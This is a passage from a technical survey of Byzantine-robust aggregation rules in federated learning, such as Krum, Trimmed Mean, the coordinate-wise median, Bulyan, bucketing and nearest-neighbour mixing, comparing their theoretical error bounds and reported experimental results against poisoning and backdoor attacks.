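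6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)),

which is 2.67 for n = 20 and f = 4. Their proof relies on the fact that, for every malicious value that survives, the server has dropped a different honest value that is at least as far from the honest average. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) still uses this coefficient, and in 2026 Bareilles and colleagues listed the exact κ* of Trimmed Mean as an open problem.

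The range of possible outputs is enough to work out the exact value. Take one parameter, and shift the honest values so that their average is 0. Let V be their variance, a the average of the n − 2f lowest values, and b the average of the f highest. Then:

1. The overall average is zero, so (n − 2f)a + fb = 0.
2. The variance cannot be lower than it would be if all the values within each group were equal, so (n − f)V ≥ (n − 2f)a² + fb².
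3. Replacing b with −(n − 2f)a/f gives a² ≤ V · f/(n − 2f).

The same bound applies at the upper end of the range. Squared errors and variances both add up over the parameters, so the bound also holds for whole vectors. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), as the first section showed, so for Trimmed Mean with k = f,

κ* = f/(n − 2f).

For n = 20 and f = 4, this is 0.33, an eighth of the 2023 bound and about a quarter of the lower bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum. By this measure, Trimmed Mean is as robust as any rule can be. Its relative advantage over Krum is greatest when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 participants, Krum's coefficient is at least 96 times as large as Trimmed Mean's.

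A smaller coefficient also gives a better guarantee for training. With exact gradients, the error that remains after many rounds is 4κG². This is 1.3G² for Trimmed Mean and 31G² for Krum, using the best known upper bound on Krum's coefficient. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) covers noisy gradients, with an algorithm that combines Trimmed Mean with momentum that the participants compute. The algorithm's error bound matches a lower bound for the problem in order of magnitude.

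Trimming more than necessary can add error. Chen and colleagues proved that if a rule is robust to k attackers and only f are present, its coefficient is at least k/(n − f − k). With 20 participants and no attackers, this lower bound is 0.25 for k = 4 and 0.67 for k = 8, while plain averaging has no error.

### How the error shrinks with more data

Even the honest average is only an estimate, because participants compute their gradients from a limited number of examples. Yin and colleagues therefore asked how close the trained model comes to the best model for the whole population from which the data are drawn. Suppose that each participant holds s examples, and let α be the malicious share of the participants (not the angle in Krum's guarantee). If β is a fixed multiple of α and at least as large as α, the final error scales as

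α/√s + 1/√(sn),

leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of parameters.

The factor 1/√s is the typical noise in one participant's gradient. In the first term, the attackers' influence is proportional to their share α. The second term is the usual sampling error for sn examples.

If 10% of 100 participants are malicious, both terms equal 0.1/√s. With 10,000 participants and the same malicious share, the second term drops to 0.01/√s but the first stays the same, so the total falls only from 0.2/√s to 0.11/√s. Recruiting more participants soon stops helping much if the malicious share stays constant. Giving each participant four times as much data halves both terms.

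The most detailed theorem is for strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least some amount λ > 0 in every direction. If L is the largest curvature of the average loss, T rounds of training give

distance to the best model ≤ (1 − λ/(L + λ))ᵀ · initial distance + (2/λ) · Δ.

The first term shrinks by the same proportion every round; for example, by 10% if L = 9λ. The second term remains however long training continues, and

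Δ is of order (vd/ε) · (β/√s + 1/√(sn)) · √(log factor).

Here v describes how widely the gradients vary, and ε is a margin such that β ≤ 1/2 − ε. The bound contains β rather than α, so an operator who trims 40% gets the bound for 40% even if only 1% of the participants are malicious. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Yin and colleagues proved the weaker result that the length of the gradient falls to √2 · Δ or less at some point in training.

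These theorems rest on three main conditions:

- All honest participants draw their data independently from the same distribution.
- The trimming fraction β is at least α and stays below 1/2 by a fixed margin.
- Each entry of the gradient has light tails, meaning that large deviations from its average become at least exponentially rare.

Here, light tails means that if X is one entry of the gradient for a single example and μ is its mean, then E exp(t(X − μ)) ≤ exp(v²t²/2) for every |t| < 1/v. Yin and colleagues verified this condition for a simple linear regression with Gaussian noise.

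In these theorems, each participant reuses the same s examples in every round, whereas the 2017 analysis of Krum assumes fresh random data each time. This reuse makes the errors in different rounds related, so Yin and colleagues bounded the error at all possible parameter settings at once.

They also proved that no algorithm can do much better, even when the task is only to estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. With constant probability, any method has an error of at least order α/√s + √(d/(sn)). This lower bound matches the upper bound in s, n and α up to logarithmic factors, but not in d.

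### The cost of many parameters and heavy tails

Trimmed Mean handles each parameter separately, so it cannot detect that several updates are shifted in the same overall direction. If attackers shift each of the output's d parameters by a small amount δ, each shift may be too small for trimming to prevent, but together they move the output by a Euclidean distance of δ√d, or 1,000δ for a model with a million parameters.

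Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, worked out what this costs when gradients may have heavier tails. They assume only that the variance of the gradient is limited in every direction. The bounds, without logarithmic factors, are:

- Trimmed Mean: √(αd/s + d²/(sn))
- Lower bound for any method: √(α/s + d/(sn))

Trimmed Mean's bound is larger by a factor of √d. A better proof could not remove this factor from the term for malicious participants, because Trimmed Mean can have an error of this size, as earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues shows. With heavier tails, the error depends on √α instead of α, so a small malicious share does more harm. At α = 0.01, √α is 0.1.

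This is consistent with the optimal value of κ*, because κ* measures the error relative to the total variance over all parameters, which also grows with d. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) compares Trimmed Mean with a rule whose error depends only on the largest variance in any one direction. If the variance is the same in every direction, the total is d times that maximum, so the guarantee for Trimmed Mean is much weaker.

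Some methods avoid part of this loss by processing each update as a whole vector. Zhu and colleagues analysed a version of one such method, filtering, that needs about αn²d³ operations. For a million parameters, d³ alone is 10¹⁸. They point to techniques that could reduce the number of operations to about nd, which is close to the number Trimmed Mean needs.

A simple modification for heavy-tailed data is to clip extreme values instead of dropping them, replacing each one with the nearest cutoff value. *Robust supervised learning with coordinate gradient descent* (2022) notes that the proofs for dropping values require light tails, while clipping also has guarantees for heavy-tailed data. The version it describes uses half of the data to set the cutoffs.

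### Comparison with the coordinate-wise median

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the participants' values for each parameter. With an odd number of participants, it is the same as Trimmed Mean with the largest possible k. In the running example it outputs 1.0, which happens to be closer to 1.14 than Trimmed Mean's 0.93.

Yin and colleagues analysed both rules. The last row of this table adds the robustness coefficients for n = 20 and f = 4, using the bounds of Allouah and colleagues for the median:

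| | Trimmed Mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| Error scales as | α/√s + 1/√(sn) | α/√s + 1/√(sn) + 1/s |
| Condition on gradients | light tails | limited variance and skewness |
| Must the operator set a limit on the malicious share? | yes | no |
| κ* | 0.33 | between 1 and 7.11 |

The median's extra term, 1/s, comes from skewness. If honest values are spread unevenly around their mean, their median differs from the mean even without an attack. This matters most when each participant has little data. For 1,000 phones with 10 examples each, 1/s is 0.1 and 1/√(sn) is 0.01. For 40 machines with 1,500 examples each, 1/s is about 0.0007 and 1/√(sn) is about 0.004, so skewness hardly matters.

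The median has the advantage when the operator cannot estimate the number of attackers or when gradients have heavy tails. In its proved bound, the term for malicious participants also grows more slowly with the number of parameters, d. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives this term as α√d/√s for the median and αd/√s for Trimmed Mean. These are upper bounds under different assumptions, so they do not prove that the median is more accurate. Zhu and colleagues compare the two rules under the same assumptions and find the same rate for both.

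### The MNIST experiments

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on the MNIST handwritten digits, dividing the training images at random among the machines. On the malicious machines, they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so a 0 became a 9. These machines then computed their gradients normally, so their updates were wrong but not extreme.

The first model was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with 40 machines of which two were malicious. The second was a convolutional neural network, a type of model designed for images, with ten machines of which one was malicious. In both cases β equalled the true malicious share. The test accuracies were:

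| | Logistic regression, 5% malicious | Convolutional network, 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Average, under attack | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median, under attack | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Trimmed Mean, under attack | 86.9% | 90.7% |

When two of 40 machines had mislabelled data, the accuracy of plain averaging fell by more than 11 percentage points. Trimmed Mean and the median each recovered at least nine tenths of that loss, and the difference between them is too small to matter. On the convolutional network, Trimmed Mean recovered about four fifths of the loss and the median about three fifths.

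The conditions favoured Trimmed Mean. The random division gave every machine similar data, the operator knew the exact number of attackers, and the attackers did not adapt to the rule. The results show that Trimmed Mean works against bad labels, but they don't show how it performs against an attacker trying to defeat it.

### What happens as the malicious share approaches β

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, varied the share of malicious institutions from 0 to 35% while keeping β at 0.30. The test used 20 simulated institutions and 12,000 artificial records meant to resemble data for fraud detection or clinical risk scoring. The institutions had different mixes of the two classes. Each malicious institution reversed the direction of its update and doubled its length.

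Plain averaging and Trimmed Mean both stayed close to their normal accuracy while the malicious share was below about 20%. Above that, the accuracy of averaging fell sharply, to 0.32 at a 35% share. Trimmed Mean declined more slowly until it stopped protecting the model near 30%, which is about where the theory predicts it will fail. With 20 participants and β = 0.30, the server drops the six highest and six lowest values, so a seventh attacker can get an extreme value into the average.

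Trimmed Mean lost accuracy before that point. With five malicious participants, one fewer than the limit, its accuracy was 0.767, compared with 0.677 for averaging and 0.841 without an attack. About 70% of the records belonged to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would have scored about 0.70. The damage is clearer in the F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the rarer class without too many false alarms. It was 0.722 without an attack, 0.393 with Trimmed Mean and 0.030 with averaging.

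In the same test, adding random noise to the updates to protect privacy reduced Trimmed Mean's accuracy to 0.651. Such noise spreads the honest values farther apart, so malicious values are less likely to be trimmed.

This is weak evidence for any exact threshold, because it comes from one artificial dataset and one kind of attack. It does support the advice Nayak draws from it, to set β above the highest malicious share the operator expects. Wu and Shi do this in their simulations, setting β five percentage points above the assumed limit on the malicious share, up to a maximum of 0.40.

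## Malicious updates that stay close to the honest ones

Krum and Trimmed Mean limit how far attackers can move the result, but neither rule reduces their influence to zero. Suppose that the two attackers in the running example send 0.7, which is also the lowest honest value, instead of −4. The honest average is still 1.14, and the rules give these results:

| Both attackers send | Plain average | Trimmed Mean | Krum |
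|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.33 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.7 |

Krum outputs 0.7 because three participants now share that value, just as it output 1.6 when the attackers copied the highest honest value. Each copy scores 0.09, while the lowest score among the other updates is 0.19. Trimmed Mean gives the same answer as before because it still averages 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1.

The plain average comes closest to 1.14. It includes the malicious values but keeps all five honest ones, whereas Trimmed Mean discards the honest 1.3 and 1.6. This does not justify averaging, because the attackers can always go back to sending −4. The server cannot remove the remaining error by examining the values more carefully, because the three copies of 0.7 are identical and only one of them is honest.

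An error of this size matters because attackers can repeat it in every round. Suppose that each training step lowers all five honest gradients by the same amount, and that the attackers keep copying the lowest one. Training stops when the rule's output reaches zero, because the server then no longer changes the model. At that point, the average honest gradient is still 0.44 with Krum, 0.21 with Trimmed Mean, and 0.13 with plain averaging.

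### Small shifts shared by many parameters

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do serious damage without sending extreme values, contrary to what early work on robust aggregation assumed. The attackers shift every parameter by the same small number of standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much honest participants disagree about that parameter. If all participants have similar data, the attackers can estimate the averages and standard deviations from their own machines, without seeing the honest updates.

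Trimmed Mean processes each parameter separately, so it cannot detect a shift that many parameters share. If honest values follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a malicious value one standard deviation above the mean does not stand out.

Krum does compare whole vectors, but honest noise makes those vectors far apart. Suppose that the noise in each of the d parameters is independent and has standard deviation σ, and that the malicious update differs from the honest mean by zσ in every parameter. The expected squared distances are then:

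- between two honest updates: 2dσ²
- between the malicious update and an honest one: (1 + z²)dσ²

If z is less than 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so it tends to get the lowest score. A second attacker who sends the same vector lowers the score further.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 51 participants and a network of about a million parameters. Without an attack, the model reached an accuracy of 59.6%. When 20% of the participants shifted their parameters by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by these proportions:

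| Aggregation rule | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed Mean | 45% |
| Krum | 66% |

Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the participants were malicious. The version of Trimmed Mean tested averages the values nearest the median instead of dropping a fixed number at each end, but Baruch and colleagues report that the attack works similarly on both versions.

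A rough calculation explains the ranking. If 12 of 51 participants are attackers and each sends a value one standard deviation too high, the plain average ends up 0.24 standard deviations too high, because the honest majority dilutes the attack. If the honest values are normally distributed, Trimmed Mean with k = 12 ends up about 0.39 too high, because it removes 12 low honest values that would have pulled the result down and keeps about half of the malicious ones. If Krum selects a malicious update, its result is a full standard deviation too high.

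Baruch and colleagues also applied a small shift to every participant, with no defence, to measure how much harm it does. A shift of half a standard deviation reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 28.4%, but on the MNIST handwritten digits only from 96.1% to 89.0%. They attribute the difference to MNIST being an easier task, on which honest participants soon agree on the right direction, so half a standard deviation is a smaller change.

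### Outputs that point away from the gradient

A small error can also reverse the direction of training. Suppose training has lowered every honest gradient in the running example by 1.0, to −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.14. If both attackers send −0.3, Krum outputs −0.3 and Trimmed Mean outputs −0.07. The errors are the same size as before, 0.44 and 0.21, but now both outputs have the wrong sign, so the server moves the parameter away from its best value.

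In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) observe that an output can be within a guaranteed distance of the true gradient and still point the wrong way, if the gradient is shorter than that distance. They designed attacks around this weakness. Against Krum, their attackers all send the same short vector, pointing opposite to the honest average.

In one example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers each send −0.1. The honest average is about 0.22. With f = 3, each malicious value has a Krum score of 0.0244, and the best honest score is 0.0304. Krum picks the value with the lowest score, so it outputs −0.1, which is outside the honest range. Trimmed Mean with k = 3 always stays within that range when there are three attackers, and here it outputs about 0.05.

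Their CIFAR-10 experiment had 25 participants, 11 of them malicious, the most that Krum's condition allows. Each update's Krum score counted its distances to 12 neighbours. The malicious updates were identical, so ten of the 12 distances were zero for each of them, while honest updates had no copies. Krum failed when the malicious vector was a tenth as long as the honest average, half as long or equally long, but withstood the attack when the vector was ten times as long. The 2017 experiments on Krum missed the problem because their attackers also sent an opposite vector but made it very long.

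Xie and colleagues tested the coordinate-wise median with 12 attackers among 25 participants. They did not test Trimmed Mean by name, but with 25 participants the median is the same rule as Trimmed Mean with k = 12. If the attackers place all their values below the honest ones, the output is the smallest of the 13 honest values. For normally distributed values, this is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the output usually has the wrong sign when the gradient is much smaller than that. In the experiment, training failed whenever the attackers sent vectors opposed to the honest average. With fewer attackers, Trimmed Mean averages more values and the effect is weaker.

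The paper also states a general condition under which attackers can reverse the median, but this condition is not sufficient for skewed data. If each honest value is 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, the condition holds, yet the median cannot be negative as long as most of the values are honest.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that none of this contradicts the theorem about Krum. For n = 25 and f = 11, the factor η(n, f) is about 59, so the theorem applies only when the noise is less than about 2% as large as the gradient. Xie and colleagues propose judging a rule by whether its average output ever points against the true gradient. This requirement is weaker than (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, but it must hold even when the noise is larger than the gradient.

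### A large error in a single parameter

In a model with many parameters, attackers can also concentrate their whole deviation in one parameter, changing it greatly while barely affecting the distances that Krum measures. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, argues that convergence is not enough to make a rule safe, because training can converge to a useless model.

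Suppose a malicious update equals the honest mean except for an error e in one parameter. Under the same approximation as before, its expected squared distance to an honest update is dσ² + e², compared with 2dσ² between two honest updates. The malicious update is therefore closer to the honest updates, on average, than they are to each other as long as e is less than √d · σ. With a million parameters, a single parameter can be wrong by almost 1,000 standard deviations. Trimmed Mean catches this error easily because it compares the participants' values for that parameter alone.

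El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with Bulyan, which combines both kinds of test:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats on the rest until it has selected n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it.

Krum removes updates that are far from the others as a whole, and the second step removes large errors in individual parameters. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3. The first step then leaves at least 2f + 3 updates, of which at most f are malicious, so the second step always has an honest majority. This requirement means that Bulyan tolerates only four attackers among 20 participants, compared with eight for Krum and nine for Trimmed Mean. In the running example, with seven participants, it could handle only one.

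Bulyan does not stop small shared shifts, because neither of its steps can detect them. In the CIFAR-10 test by Baruch and colleagues, the model lost 52% of its accuracy under Bulyan, more than under Trimmed Mean alone. One reason is that Bulyan's first step can increase the share of malicious updates. With 12 attackers among 51 participants, this step uses Krum to select 27 updates. If all 12 malicious updates are selected, their share rises from 24% to 44%.

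### Errors in different parameters from different participants

In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) studied a broader kind of failure, in which the corrupt values for different parameters can come from different participants. A faulty network connection could cause this by altering parts of many messages. They call a rule dimensionally Byzantine-resilient if it copes with such failures as long as fewer than half of the values for each parameter are corrupt.

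Krum cannot have this property. With seven participants and seven parameters, an attacker could corrupt the first participant's value for the first parameter, the second participant's value for the second parameter, and so on. Every update would then contain one error, as large as the attacker likes. Krum outputs one of these updates, so its output would contain an error too. Xie and colleagues proved that the same is true of every rule that returns one of the updates it receives. Multi-Krum does little better, because averaging m updates only divides each error by m.

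Trimmed Mean with k = 1 handles this example because each parameter has one corrupt value and six honest ones, so any corrupt value that survives trimming lies within the honest range. The 2018 paper proves dimensional resilience for the coordinate-wise median and for an average of the values nearest to it, and *Phocas* extends the analysis to Trimmed Mean.

### Attacks fitted to a known rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can search for the most harmful update that the rule will accept. Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong (2020) framed this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker pushes the model as far as possible in the opposite direction from honest training. They solved it separately for Krum and for Trimmed Mean.

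Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, repeated both attacks with 100 participants, of whom 20 were malicious, and told each rule the correct number. Half of each participant's data came from one class, so honest updates differed considerably. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with pictures of clothing. The test accuracies were:

| | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
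| MNIST, no attack | 95.5% | 89.7% | 94.0% |
| MNIST, attack fitted to Krum | 89.2% | 9.8% | 79.8% |
| MNIST, attack fitted to Trimmed Mean | 74.9% | 89.9% | 70.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 88.9% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack fitted to Krum | 10.0% | 10.0% | 69.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack fitted to Trimmed Mean | 10.0% | 83.9% | 72.2% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. Krum fell to that level under the attack designed for it, but the attack designed for Trimmed Mean did not reduce Krum's accuracy. This all-or-nothing pattern is to be expected from a rule that keeps a single update. Trimmed Mean lost between 14 and 24 percentage points of accuracy under both attacks but never fell to 10%.

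The 20 attackers were well within Krum's condition n > 2f + 2, which would have allowed 48. Meeting that condition does not guarantee a useful model, and Krum also failed in a September 2026 experiment where the condition held. Keeping the choice of rule secret would not help much, because the attack fitted to Krum also lowered Trimmed Mean's accuracy on MNIST by 14 points, and Baruch and colleagues used the same malicious updates against every rule they tested.

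Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) proposed a more general approach, which limits the distance between the malicious update and the honest ones. In their min-max attack, the attackers move the malicious update as far as possible in a harmful direction, but keep it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A rule that checks for unusual distances therefore doesn't detect it. The attackers can move the update farther when the honest updates differ more from each other.

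A recent test suggests that simple versions of this attack do only modest damage. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten participants per round, two of them malicious. The malicious update was the honest mean minus a fixed multiple of the honest spread. Accuracy, averaged over all rounds, fell from 55.2% to 51.8% with Trimmed Mean and from 51.7% to 50.8% with Multi-Krum. Krum scored 26.4% under attack, but it scored only 26.8% without one, so the attack did not cause its poor result. Tripathi and colleagues did not optimise the update against each rule, so their test provides little evidence about how much damage a determined attacker could do.

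### Backdoors

Some attackers want the model to work normally except when the input contains a particular trigger, which makes it give an answer the attacker chose. An operator who checks only the model's accuracy on ordinary data will not notice this backdoor.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, August 2026) shows how this could matter for safety. The study simulates four airlines that jointly train a model, each using sensor records from 50 simulated jet engines. The model estimates how many operating cycles an engine has left and whether it will fail within the next 30. One malicious airline alters 30% of its training examples, replacing the last reading of a temperature sensor with an unusually low value and labeling the engine healthy. The attack succeeds when the trained model classifies a failing engine as healthy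 because of that reading.

These are averages over five runs:

| | Plain average | Trimmed Mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, four participants | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| Attack success, six participants | 45.8% | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| Error in remaining life with no attack, four participants | 16.6 cycles | 16.7 cycles | 18.7 cycles |

Under plain averaging, the backdoor raised the error on ordinary data only from 16.6 to 16.9 cycles, well within the variation between runs.

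With four participants and k = 1, Trimmed Mean averages the two middle values for each parameter, so the average can include the attacker's values in many of the model's 30,018 parameters. Krum accepts or rejects the update as a whole. Training on altered data apparently made the malicious update different enough for Krum to reject it most of the time. However, Krum's predictions were about two cycles worse even without an attack. On a harder dataset with more varied flight conditions, the attack succeeded 16.1% of the time against Krum and 99.9% against averaging.

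Krum's guarantee needs at least five participants when f = 1, a condition that the result with six participants meets but the result with four does not. Mitra and colleagues also report that Krum was the only rule to withstand two attackers out of four, each of which reversed its update and made it ten times as long. That result depends on the attackers sending different vectors. With n = 4 and f = 1, each Krum score counts only one neighbour, so two identical malicious updates would both have scored zero and Krum would have selected one of them.

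The malicious airline trained normally and did nothing else to keep its updates close to the honest ones. Baruch and colleagues had already tested attackers who deliberately stayed close. In their test, 12 of the 51 participants taught a CIFAR-10 model to misclassify any image with a bright square in one corner, while keeping every parameter close to the honest mean. The backdoor worked on 95.1% of such images under Krum, 80.7% under Trimmed Mean and only 7.3% under plain averaging. The order was the reverse in the aircraft study.

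However, averaging is not a reliable defence against backdoors. When the attackers on MNIST used larger shifts and gave the backdoor more weight, the backdoor worked every time under averaging. Krum's success in the aircraft study also does not carry over to attacks designed around how Krum selects updates. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) reports near-total success for such attacks.

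### Momentum as a remedy

All these attacks exploit the spread of the honest updates, so one remedy is to reduce that spread. Karimireddy and colleagues (2021) proposed that participants send momentum instead of fresh gradients, and that the server take earlier rounds into account. A malicious shift that looks like ordinary noise in any one round can still add up over hundreds of rounds, because it keeps the same direction while honest noise varies.

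In the earlier example, momentum cut honest noise to about 7% of its original length, but it does not shrink a constant malicious shift. A shift that was one standard deviation from the honest mean, and therefore unremarkable, is now about 14 standard deviations away, so either rule can reject it. Attackers can make their shift one fourteenth as large, but it then does correspondingly less harm in each round.

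The robust rule is still necessary because an attacker can skip the averaging and send anything. Farhadkhani and colleagues also found that momentum alone was not enough against some attacks.

Momentum reduces only the noise from random sampling. Participants with different data disagree in the same way every round, so averaging over time doesn't remove that disagreement. The honest values in the running example differ because the data differ, so momentum would not stop the two attackers from moving Krum to 0.7 and Trimmed Mean to 0.93.

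### How many attackers a real system faces

Most of the experiments above gave the attackers between 20% and 48% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) argued that real deployments face far smaller malicious shares. An attacker who wanted 20% of a system with ten million phones would have to control two million of them. On this view, hardly anyone could carry out the most damaging of these attacks against a large service.

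The argument supports Trimmed Mean more than Krum, whose worst-case error stays large relative to the honest spread even when there are few attackers. In experiments by Baruch and colleagues, Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% of participants malicious, which is consistent with this.

This is less reassuring for small federations. If four airlines train a model together, one compromised airline is 25% of the participants, and in a group of ten hospitals, one is 10%. Systems that let anyone register are vulnerable for a different reason. A fake participant may cost far less than a phone, and an attacker who registers enough of them can become the majority.

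## Failures that need no clever attacker: differing data, small rounds and wrong settings

Krum and Trimmed Mean can produce a bad model even when nobody is attacking them. Both rules discard updates that differ from the rest, and an honest participant with unusual data may send such updates in every round. Both also depend on a setting, f for Krum and β for Trimmed Mean, that the operator has to guess. Even if the guess fits the whole population, it can be wrong for the few participants in one round.

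### Two groups of honest participants

Suppose 20 participants train a model with one parameter, and f = 4. Nine send 1 and eleven send 0 because they have two different kinds of data. Krum scores each update by adding up its distances to the 14 nearest other updates. For an update of 0, ten of those are also 0 and four are 1, so its score is 4. For an update of 1, only eight are also 1, so its score is 6. Krum outputs 0, and the nine participants who sent 1 have no effect on the model. Multi-Krum with m = 16 keeps all eleven zeros but only five of the ones, and outputs their average, 0.31.

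If everyone is honest, the true average is 0.45. If four of the participants who sent 0 are malicious, the honest average is 9/16, or about 0.56, and Krum's error is larger. These four attackers only send 0, as seven honest participants also do. Bareilles and colleagues used this second case to prove their lower bound of 1.29 on Krum's κ*.

Trimmed Mean with k = 4 works much better on this example. It drops four zeros and four ones, averages the other twelve values and outputs 0.42. But it fails in the same way when the minority is smaller. If 16 honest participants send 0 and four send 1, it drops all four ones and outputs 0, although the average is 0.2. A parameter never changes if at most k participants send a nonzero value for it. In a model with many parameters, different participants can be in the minority for different ones, so the rule may discard each participant's values for the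 parameters where its data are unusual.

Heavier trimming silences larger minorities. With nine ones and eleven zeros, Trimmed Mean gives these results:

| Values dropped at each end (k) | Values left | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 |

With k = 9, only the two middle values remain, so Trimmed Mean becomes the coordinate-wise median and ignores the nine ones, as Krum does.

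### Accuracy lost to honest disagreement

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this effect in training with no attackers. They took the MNIST handwritten digits and removed images until each digit was about half as common as the one before it. They then sorted the images by digit and divided them among the participants, so that each participant saw only a few digits.

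Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The test images had the same imbalance, with the three most common digits making up about seven eighths of them, so a model could score close to 90% while failing on most of the rarer digits. Karimireddy and colleagues interpret the result this way. When participants had similar data, all three rules scored above 97%.

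They also tried an attack that takes little skill. Five of 25 participants copied one honest participant's update in every round, much as the attackers in the running example copied 0.7. When all digits were equally common but still sorted, accuracy was 92.7% with averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. When participants had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% with all three under the same attack.

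In another test, a few of the 20 participants trained on wrong labels, and Krum selected one of them in almost every round. The setup probably helped these malicious participants, because they could all draw on the whole dataset, so their updates would resemble one another, while each honest participant had only its own part of it.

### Averaging updates before applying the rule

One remedy is to make the updates more alike before the rule compares them. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing:

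1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them into groups of s.
2. It averages the updates in each group.
3. It applies Krum, Trimmed Mean or another rule to the averages.

In the example with eleven zeros and nine ones, a typical shuffle into pairs gives three averages of 0, five of 0.5 and two of 1. Krum then outputs 0.5, close to the true average of 0.45. Over random shuffles, bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, the bucket size.

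With pairs, Krum's accuracy on the imbalanced digits rose from 89.9% to 93.3%, and the median's from 80.4% to 95.6%. Against the copying attack, Krum improved from 37.3% to 53.2% and the median from 64.3% to 78.6%. Both were still well below plain averaging.

The drawback of bucketing is that one malicious update spoils the average of its whole group. If four of 20 participants are attackers, up to four of the ten pairs may contain one, which can double the malicious share from 20% to 40%. Krum needs n > 2f + 2, so it tolerates at most three attackers with ten pairs, down from eight with 20 separate updates. Trimmed Mean's limit falls from nine to four. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that pairing can lower the malicious share a rule withstands from one half to one quarter.

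Allouah and colleagues also object that bucketing depends on luck. Some shuffles put similar updates in the same bucket, which leaves the averages as far apart as the original updates. Attackers can do the most damage in those rounds.

In their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the rule to these averages, without any shuffling. In the two-group example, each 0 becomes 5/16, or about 0.31, because its 16 nearest updates are eleven zeros and five ones. Each 1 becomes 9/16, or about 0.56. Krum now outputs 0.31 instead of 0. Every average includes at least n − 2f honest updates, even when it replaces a malicious update.

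Allouah and colleagues compared the two remedies on MNIST with 17 participants, four of them malicious. The participants had very different mixtures of digits and sent momentum instead of fresh gradients. Each score is the highest accuracy reached in 800 rounds, averaged over five runs. Without an attack, averaging reached 98.0%.

| | Wrong labels | Copying one honest participant | Worst of five attacks |
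|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.8% | 86.8% | 10.2% |
| Krum with bucketing | 56.2% | 94.9% | 36.1% |
| Krum with mixing | 93.1% | 97.7% | 70.1% |
| Trimmed Mean | 36.9% | 89.8% | 27.5% |
| Trimmed Mean with bucketing | 70.2% | 94.4% | 42.8% |
| Trimmed Mean with mixing | 94.8% | 96.0% | 79.0% |

The first column is the most worrying for an ordinary federation, because a careless participant can mislabel data as easily as a malicious one. Without a remedy, wrong labels at four of 17 participants reduced Krum's accuracy nearly to the level of guessing.

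Bucketing did not always help. Against the small shared shifts of *A Little Is Enough*, it lowered Trimmed Mean's accuracy from 76.2% to 55.9%. Pairing 17 updates gives nine averages, and dropping the four highest and four lowest leaves one, so Trimmed Mean was again the same as the median. Trimmed Mean and the median got identical scores in every test with bucketing.

Mixing takes more computation, about as much as Krum itself, since the server must find every update's neighbours. Allouah and colleagues proved that it keeps the limit of f < n/2 and that it changes a robustness coefficient of κ to at most

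8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

According to Wang and colleagues, this bound is smaller than κ only when the fraction of attackers, f/n, is below κ/(8 + 9κ). For Krum's known upper bound on κ, that threshold is just under 10%. With one attacker among 20 participants, Krum's guarantee improves from 6.2 to 3.0, but with four attackers it worsens from 7.8 to 17.5. For Trimmed Mean, whose κ* is f/(n − 2f), the formula always gives exactly eight times the original value.

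The experimental results are far better than these bounds but don't contradict them. Mixing cannot improve Trimmed Mean's worst case, which is already the best possible, but it can still help against the attacks tried in the experiments. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would capture the gain.

### The error that no rule removes

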